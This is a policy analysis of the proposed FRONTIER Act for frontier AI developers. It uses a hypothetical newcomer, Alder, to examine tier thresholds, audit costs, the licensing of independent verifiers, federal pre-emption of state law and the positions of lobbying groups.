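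Alder enters the middle tier almost three years before it would reach California's top tier. It then faces slightly stricter disclosure rules at registration than its publicly traded rivals. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did in the past five years. A publicly traded company has to name only owners of at least 50%, and most have none. Alder would therefore list its main investors, while a publicly traded company like Microsoft might list nobody. The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security must publish a list of registered companies, but it is unclear from the text whether the owners' names would appear on it. Any good public reason to know who owns a frontier laboratory would also apply to publicly traded ones.

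### Cheaper audits, and a step to climb

Suppose that the middle tier's duties cost $7 million a year and that the top tier raises the total to $50 million. If every frontier developer had to meet all of these duties, Alder's first bill would exceed its revenue. With tiers, it pays about 6% of its $120 million revenue in year two and about 0.5% of its $9.7 billion revenue in year six. The tiers largely work as their drafters intended. The burden is heaviest when Alder enters the middle tier, but even then $7 million is only about a third of 1% of its AI spending that year.

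Alder would be making a very bad decision if it stopped just short of the top tier, as one might worry the next serious rival would. Moving up costs it another $43 million a year. At a 10% profit margin, that is the profit on $430 million of sales, or about 16 days of Alder's sales in year six.

Only a company that grows slowly or spends little has a real choice about whether to enter the top tier. A developer with $6 billion in revenue and $9.5 billion in AI spending over three years stays in the middle tier because the bill requires a top-tier company to pass both the revenue and spending thresholds. It could keep its spending just below $10 billion and never need anyone to judge whether its safeguards are adequate. King, who supports the bill, points to the opposite case, a research venture that spends well over $10 billion before it earns anything. He would put a company in the top tier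 if it passed either threshold.

His change would bring Alder into the top tier 13 months sooner, at the start of year five, after it earned $1.1 billion in revenue the previous year. That would be a real burden on a newcomer, but a company that has spent $10 billion in three years can afford it, and its models may be as dangerous as anyone's. Finding an IVO would be a bigger problem for Alder.

### A licence for the auditor

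Under the disclosure rules, Alder can release a model without anyone's approval. That remains true in the top tier, but there Alder must hire an IVO, and only the Under Secretary can license IVOs. Operating without one could bring fines of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, which is more than a third of Alder's profit in year six at a 10% margin. If no IVO will take Alder as a client, the effect is similar to being denied a licence, except that Alder can keep selling its models and hope that a court will be lenient about the fines.

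An IVO might turn a developer away for reasons unrelated to safety. To license an IVO, the Under Secretary must find that "every element" of its plan, including its benchmarks and methods, is adequate for the models it will assess. IVOs will probably write those plans around existing models, which belong to the incumbents. Suppose Alder's model works differently and the approved tests fit it badly. The IVO would have to change its methods, and it could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, so refusing Alder would be less risky for the IVO. Whoever shapes the approved tests therefore also affects which developers can find an assessor, which links the standard-setting channel to the permission channel.

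The power to revoke an IVO's licence also gives officials an indirect way to pressure a developer. An emergency order against Alder needs written reasons, and Congress gets a copy within days. Revoking the licence of Alder's IVO requires findings about the IVO, and the bill sets no similar duty to notify Congress. Alder would then need a new IVO quickly, because the text gives it no grace period, although the regulations might. An official with a grudge would still need some ground for the revocation, and a court could presumably review it, so such abuse is not likely, but it is worth guarding against. Congress could give clients of an IVO that loses its licence six months to find another without penalty.

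Giving the Under Secretary a public source of test methods and a way to check whether an IVO's refusal was reasonable would be better than allowing unlicensed assessors, which would let a developer hire anybody. The July text doesn't mention CAISI, the federal testing centre. King thinks CAISI could supply methods that government and industry share, while other officials handle licensing and enforcement. Shared methods would also help new IVOs get started, since they wouldn't have to invent every test themselves.

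### Ceilings and floors

Pre-emption means that federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling displaces state rules on the subject whether they are stricter or weaker, while a floor displaces only the weaker ones. The July text requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A floor would replace California's deadline with the federal one but still allow a state to require a report within 24 hours, which a ceiling would prevent.

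The July text sets a ceiling on state rules for three subjects: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing, and incident reporting. States could still pass general laws that don't single out AI developers, regulate how people use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own purchases. California's whistleblower protection would probably survive too, because it falls outside the three subjects, and this matters because the July text has no whistleblower section.

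Industry groups mostly want a ceiling. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argues for a single national rulebook. According to Broadband Breakfast, it counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimated that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes would follow. Neither figure is very relevant to the FRONTIER Act. The state bills cover AI of every kind, whereas the Act targets frontier laws, which three states have, with nearly identical thresholds. Following three similar sets of rules is inconvenient for Alder but is hardly a barrier to entry.

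Trahan has supported a floor since her November revision, and many critics of the June draft also support one. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog group, complained that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling". The Senate strongly backed the states' position in July 2025, when it voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

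Federal ceilings and floors affect the two kinds of capture differently. Suppose lobbyists have a 30% chance of gutting a frontier law in any one legislature, and that each legislature's decision is independent. Under a ceiling, they need to gut only one law. Under a floor, if Congress and three states each have a law, they have to gut all four, and the chance of that is below 1%. But a floor raises the risk of a rule that protects incumbents, such as an approval that takes a year. If each legislature has a 10% chance of passing such a rule, the risk rises from 10% with one legislature to 34% with four, and a company that wants to sell everywhere has to obey the most burdensome rule.

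Both effects would be smaller than if the contests were independent, because the same companies lobby in every capital and the states copy one another. Still, a floor makes weak rules less likely and rules that entrench incumbents more likely. Most of the evidence on AI lobbying so far suggests that weak rules are the bigger danger, which favours a floor. Congress could limit the burden on newcomers by letting states add duties only for developers in the federal top tier. Alder would then follow one set of frontier rules until year six, while the largest laboratories could face further duties from states such as California.

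A floor is hard to apply when neither of two laws is stricter overall, and Trahan's full text will need to address this. California's ban on false statements is broader than the July bill's, but its duty to report a loss of control is narrower. If courts compare the laws provision by provision, a developer must follow the stricter version of each provision, which is safer for the public but more work for a small legal team.

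The ceiling also interacts badly with the Under Secretary's power to raise the coverage thresholds. A company that a higher threshold removed from the federal tiers would not come back under state frontier law, because the pre-emption clause covers developers of AI models generally, whether or not they have federal duties. The Under Secretary could therefore reduce a company's duties in all fifty states with a single regulation.

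The July text also sets no delay for pre-emption but gives large developers at least a year to publish a framework, so California's framework duty could disappear a year before its federal replacement began. IVO assessments would start later still. The pre-emption clause may not cover existing laws, because it bars only "new substantive obligations", which could mean obligations that states create after the bill becomes law. But Rep. Trahan's office said in its July summary that the clause was aimed at the three existing state laws. Congress could easily close the gap by ending each state duty on the day the matching federal duty begins.

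States would keep some power to enforce the federal rules. A state attorney general could opt in to receive developers' reports and could sue for penalties. This is a useful safeguard against a lenient administration, but the state's case stops if the US Attorney General sues over the same violations. It can resume only if a court dismisses the federal case without a binding resolution on the merits. An administration friendly to a developer could perhaps block a state's case by filing its own and settling it for very little.

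### Who supports it, and what OpenAI endorsed

Support for the legislation changed as its pre-emption of state law narrowed. In *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*, Public Citizen condemned the June draft as a proposal "Big Tech is celebrating". Public Knowledge, a consumer group, also opposed the draft but called the July bill the best proposal so far, according to *ICYMI*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

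Safety researchers changed their views in a similar way. Charlie Bullock had thought the June draft harmful on balance, but he called its successor "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced" in *What They're Saying*, a press release from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The release quotes people from nine organisations, mostly research and advocacy groups, but nobody from a frontier developer or CCIA. TechNet, which represents technology executives, responded to the July bill by calling for a federal framework on national security risks and describing the broader June draft as "a constructive starting point".

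A press release leaves out opponents, and some companies may support the bill quietly. But the trade groups were most enthusiastic about the version that blocked the most state law. This suggests they value pre-emption more than any burden the audits might put on a rival, a motive closer to weakening oversight than to entrenching incumbents.

In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, published in July, OpenAI's Lehane (2026) welcomed what he called "reverse federalism", in which states align their safety laws while the federal government builds a national standard. In September the company backed mandatory outside audits, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported, but it did not endorse the whole FRONTIER Act.

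If self-interest is behind OpenAI's endorsement, the company is more likely to want a comfortable audit than to want to keep out newcomers like Alder, because the July text lets a developer choose and pay its own auditor. Critics could fairly point out that OpenAI had just promised to let outside evaluators into its offices, so an audit law would mostly make other companies do what OpenAI was about to do anyway. But OpenAI would be in the top tier, with the most expensive assessments, while Alder would have years of lighter duties. A company trying to keep Alder out would do better to ask for the same audits for everyone.

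The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, is suspicious of the sponsors' ties to industry. It notes that an earlier report by Obernolte's AI task force won praise from OpenAI and from an advocacy group that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI helped to found. That report treated pre-emption as something to study, so the praise is weak evidence of how this bill would affect a competitor.

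### The case for the bill, and the strongest objections

The best argument for the bill is that the alternative is worse. No mandatory federal oversight of frontier models exists, and in 2026 the White House improvised to fill the gap. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in Trahan's release, thought outside evaluation was a good way to build capacity beyond such improvised responses and to see what laboratories do internally. King adds that the bill avoids writing today's technical standards into law. Congress could later replace a threshold without rewriting the rest.

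That flexibility should worry anyone who fears entrenchment. Congress could turn verification into a licence with a short amendment requiring a verifier's approval before release, and verifiers would have a reason to argue for it. This is the strongest free-market objection, and it doesn't depend on the bill's present costs, which are modest. It supports putting an end date on the IVO system, or at least requiring a separate vote on any approval requirement, but it seems too speculative to justify having no federal law at all.

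Safety groups mostly want to improve the bill, a position summed up in the title of Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute asked Congress to keep state laws in force until their federal replacements are ready. King wants officials to be able to lower the compute threshold as well as raise it. King would also cover any model that scores high enough on benchmarks for dangerous abilities, which would bring in small but dangerous models but give newcomers less certainty.

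Their most serious objection should be that the parts of the July text that weaken oversight reinforce one another. A very large developer picks its own IVO, has no express duty to make the corrections its IVO recommends, and under the ceiling faces no stricter state frontier law. Trahan's floor would fix the last of these problems, but the first two would remain unless the new text changes them. Fixing those two would cost Alder nothing until its sixth year.
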